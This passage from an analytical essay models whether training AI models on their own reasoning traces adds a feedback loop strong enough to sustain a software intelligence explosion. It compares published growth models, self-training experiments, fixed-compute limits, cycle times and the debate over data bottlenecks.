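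Forethought's own steps give nearly the same result. Self-generated traces would enter mainly through the post-training step, which multiplied *r* by about 1.45. Post-training therefore supplies 0.45/1.45, or 31%, of the software progress Forethought counts. Removing that step lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.83. If all the post-training gains came from self-generated traces, the trace loop would add back 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.155, for a total of 0.98. That assumption is extreme, since the step also covers better prompts and the software that lets a model use tools.

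### Whether published models have such a term

The closest parameter is in the fullest growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, where better AI raises economic output, higher output pays for more data, and more data raises capability. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of output to capability multiplied by the elasticity of capability to data. This product has the same form as *de*, but the loop runs through the economy.

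The loop in which a company trains on its model's own traces is faster than the economic loop, because it can run within months and without the company selling anything. Data from purchased expert answers and customers' conversations belongs to the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate either elasticity.

Other published work mostly goes without a separate term:

- Forethought says that it did not model how synthetic data generation might work.
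- Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* lists three loops, with rough chances that each could sustain acceleration alone: software (50%), chip technology (65%) and chip production (80%).
- According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast when AI will automate them.
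- Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for any network of research sectors that help one another. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Trace generation could be one more sector in such a network.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number used for epidemics to AI progress. The adapted number equals *χa*/*σ*, where *a* is how much a better model could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and *σ* is how fast research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one model generation to the next. Burtsev says that existing evidence doesn't identify these quantities separately.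 A version for reasoning traces would need its own *χ*, the fraction of the model's attempts that pass a verifier and improve the next model.

Burtsev also shows that companies that are each below the threshold can pass it together if improvements flow between them. Distillation mostly carries improvements from the leading company to its followers. If nothing flows back, the whole network is as strong as its strongest member, so copying a leader's traces helps the followers catch up but doesn't strengthen the leader's own loop.

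### Comparison with repeated self-training

Experiments with small models offer an independent check on the loop term. Suppose each round of self-training replaces all the old traces and changes nothing else. A model that is 1% better writes traces that are *e*% more useful, which make the next model *de*% better. The round ratio, the gain from one round divided by the gain from the previous round, then equals *de*.

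Costello and colleagues came close to these conditions because they discarded old traces and reused the same problems and answer key. Their smaller Gemma model had ratios of 0.33 and 0.26 before the gains became too small to measure, and the larger one had ratios of about 0.1. The illustrative loop term of 0.15 lies between the two models' ratios, but the experiment was so narrow that this is mild support at best.

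R-Diverse, in which a model invents new maths problems each round, had a ratio of 0.67 to 0.84, depending on which group's score for the base model is right. With *h* = 0.5, even a loop term of 0.67 would require traces to account for 134% of software progress, which is impossible. The ratio is probably this high because R-Diverse also gave the model new problems and more RL in each round, not just better traces. R-Zero, its predecessor, eventually got worse with further rounds, which no constant exponent can describe.

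### Exponents that change

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce growth spurts because it helps with some parts of training more than others. Suppose training requires two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency *A* is given by 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI improves only *A*₂ and the two start equal, doubling *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by a third. Once *A*₂ is 100 times *A*₁, another doubling raises it by only 0.5%.

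Traces could run into the same limit. Models can write and check huge numbers of solutions in maths and programming, but research also requires skills that no program can grade. As checked traces become plentiful, the lack of these other skills would limit capability, and *d* would fall towards zero.

Some exponents may rise instead. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so *b* has been growing. A model that is better at spotting flawed questions may also produce more useful traces, which would raise *e*. In Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number rises above 1 as AI research becomes more automated, then drops back below 1 as improvements get harder to find, with a burst of fast progress in between.

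The same progress can look like rapid growth or a plateau, depending on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, converge as compute grows, while the underlying ability may keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The choice of scale doesn't affect the loop terms, because a scale that doubles *a* and *d* halves *b* and *e*. But a self-sustaining acceleration could still look like a curve flattening near 100% on a benchmark.

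### Fixed compute

The condition for acceleration assumes that training compute stays the same, but some past software progress may have depended on compute growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Better algorithms then raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*, after which capability stays at *T*² until the company gets more chips.

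Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that progress might be half as fast with fixed compute, which would halve *r* and could well block the explosion. Halving the research loop in the numbers above reduces it from 0.41 to 0.20 and the sum to 0.35. Halving Forethought's *r* of 1.2 would partly double-count the effect of fixed compute, because that earlier estimate already includes a cut for fixed hardware.

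The trace loop may also depend on scale. RL did not improve DeepSeek's smallest models much on AIME, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from a round of self-training. Cunningham and colleagues argue, however, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing. With a fixed budget, researchers might look for methods that suit it.

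Writing traces also takes chips, which the simple equation for *D* leaves out. A more realistic one is:

yearly addition to *D* = *C*^*e* × *K*^*k*

*K* is the compute used to write traces. Past growth in *D* came partly from growth in *K*. For example, OpenAI used ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1. With compute fixed, *K* stops growing. If growth in *K* supplied half of the growth in useful traces, the loop term is 0.075 instead of 0.15, and the sum falls from 0.56 to 0.48.

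A company could move chips from experiments to trace generation, but that slows the research loop. It could also make its models run on less compute, so that the same chips generate more traces. Cunningham and colleagues include a related loop, in which AI finds ways to run models on less compute and the company uses the savings to run more AI researchers. They think this loop is currently weak. In METR's tests on speeding up the training of a small model, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

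### The time each cycle takes

The equations also let better traces raise capability immediately, whereas a real developer has to generate the text, filter it and train on it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of a feedback loop its generation time. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date, however large the improvement in each cycle.

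Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow the research loop. Software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles if models don't need retraining, and six times if they do, because the company has to use one doubling to make training runs twice as fast. The delay is larger in a spreadsheet version that starts with training runs of 30 to 100 days, where the explosion takes two to three times as long.

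Self-distillation shortens the cycle because a new base model can learn from stored traces instead of repeating the earlier RL. Researchers can then apply each new method to a capable model sooner, so the traces may speed up research more than their loop term suggests.

### The dispute over data

Forethought's 2026 article is the fullest defence of the view that data will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Its author accepts that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may be better data. Developers have improved that data by filtering the internet, paying experts and building tasks from existing software, all of which draw on quality that people had already produced. To go beyond the best human work, AI has to make better examples than any that exist.

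The article also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of papers. They would have to write a large and varied set of examples themselves, which takes compute.

Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps are about the same size at every stage. If each step was expected to be faster than the last, it still will be when every step takes 50% longer. In the equations above, this multiplies the yearly addition to *D* by a constant such as 2/3, which delays progress but leaves *de* unchanged. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

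The sceptics Transformer interviewed expect the handicap to last much longer. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that take real-world experience to learn, including research taste and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of recordings wouldn't be enough, and the delays would add up to several years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

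Another objection is that current models don't understand messy real-world work well enough to create realistic training data for it, and won't until they have that data. The sceptics point to self-driving cars, which learned partly by methods like AlphaZero's but took decades to develop because each round of real-world testing is slow.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that AI doesn't need examples of every job if it can invent a learning method as efficient as a person's. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. The learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go, so a method that AI develops on digital tasks could work elsewhere. This reply assumes that AI can already do research well enough to find such a method. Forethought itself considers data bottlenecks plausible while companies are still trying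 to automate AI research.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the handicap stays constant or grows with capability. The self-training experiments suggest that the answer depends on the verifier. The handicap stays constant with a Python interpreter but grows with a majority vote like R-Zero's, which lowers *e*. AI research contains both kinds of task, since a program can time a training run but can't easily determine whether an experiment was worth doing.

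Forethought's claim that the explosion doesn't rely on more data also needs a qualification. Forethought defines software progress as getting the same capability from less compute and less data, but the measured rates also include growth in the number of traces and purchased problems.

Human-made problems and checks are the part of the remainder that matters most here. If they supplied a share *p* of software progress, and the supply of human work can't keep growing, that share belongs to neither loop:

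corrected sum = (1 − *s* − *p*) × 0.585 + *s* × *h*

With *s* = 0.3, *h* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2, the sum falls from 0.56 to 0.44. Moving ten percentage points of software progress from methods to traces lowers the sum by less than 0.01, while moving them to human-made data lowers it by about 0.06. Forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration therefore depend less on the split between methods and traces than on how much progress came from human-made problems and checks.

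That share could still become part of a feedback loop again. Revenue from better models pays for more experts, which is the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Models also already do much of the work of turning textbooks and software into training problems. If they learn to write good problems and reliable checks themselves, *p* would shrink and the same work would count towards the research loop.
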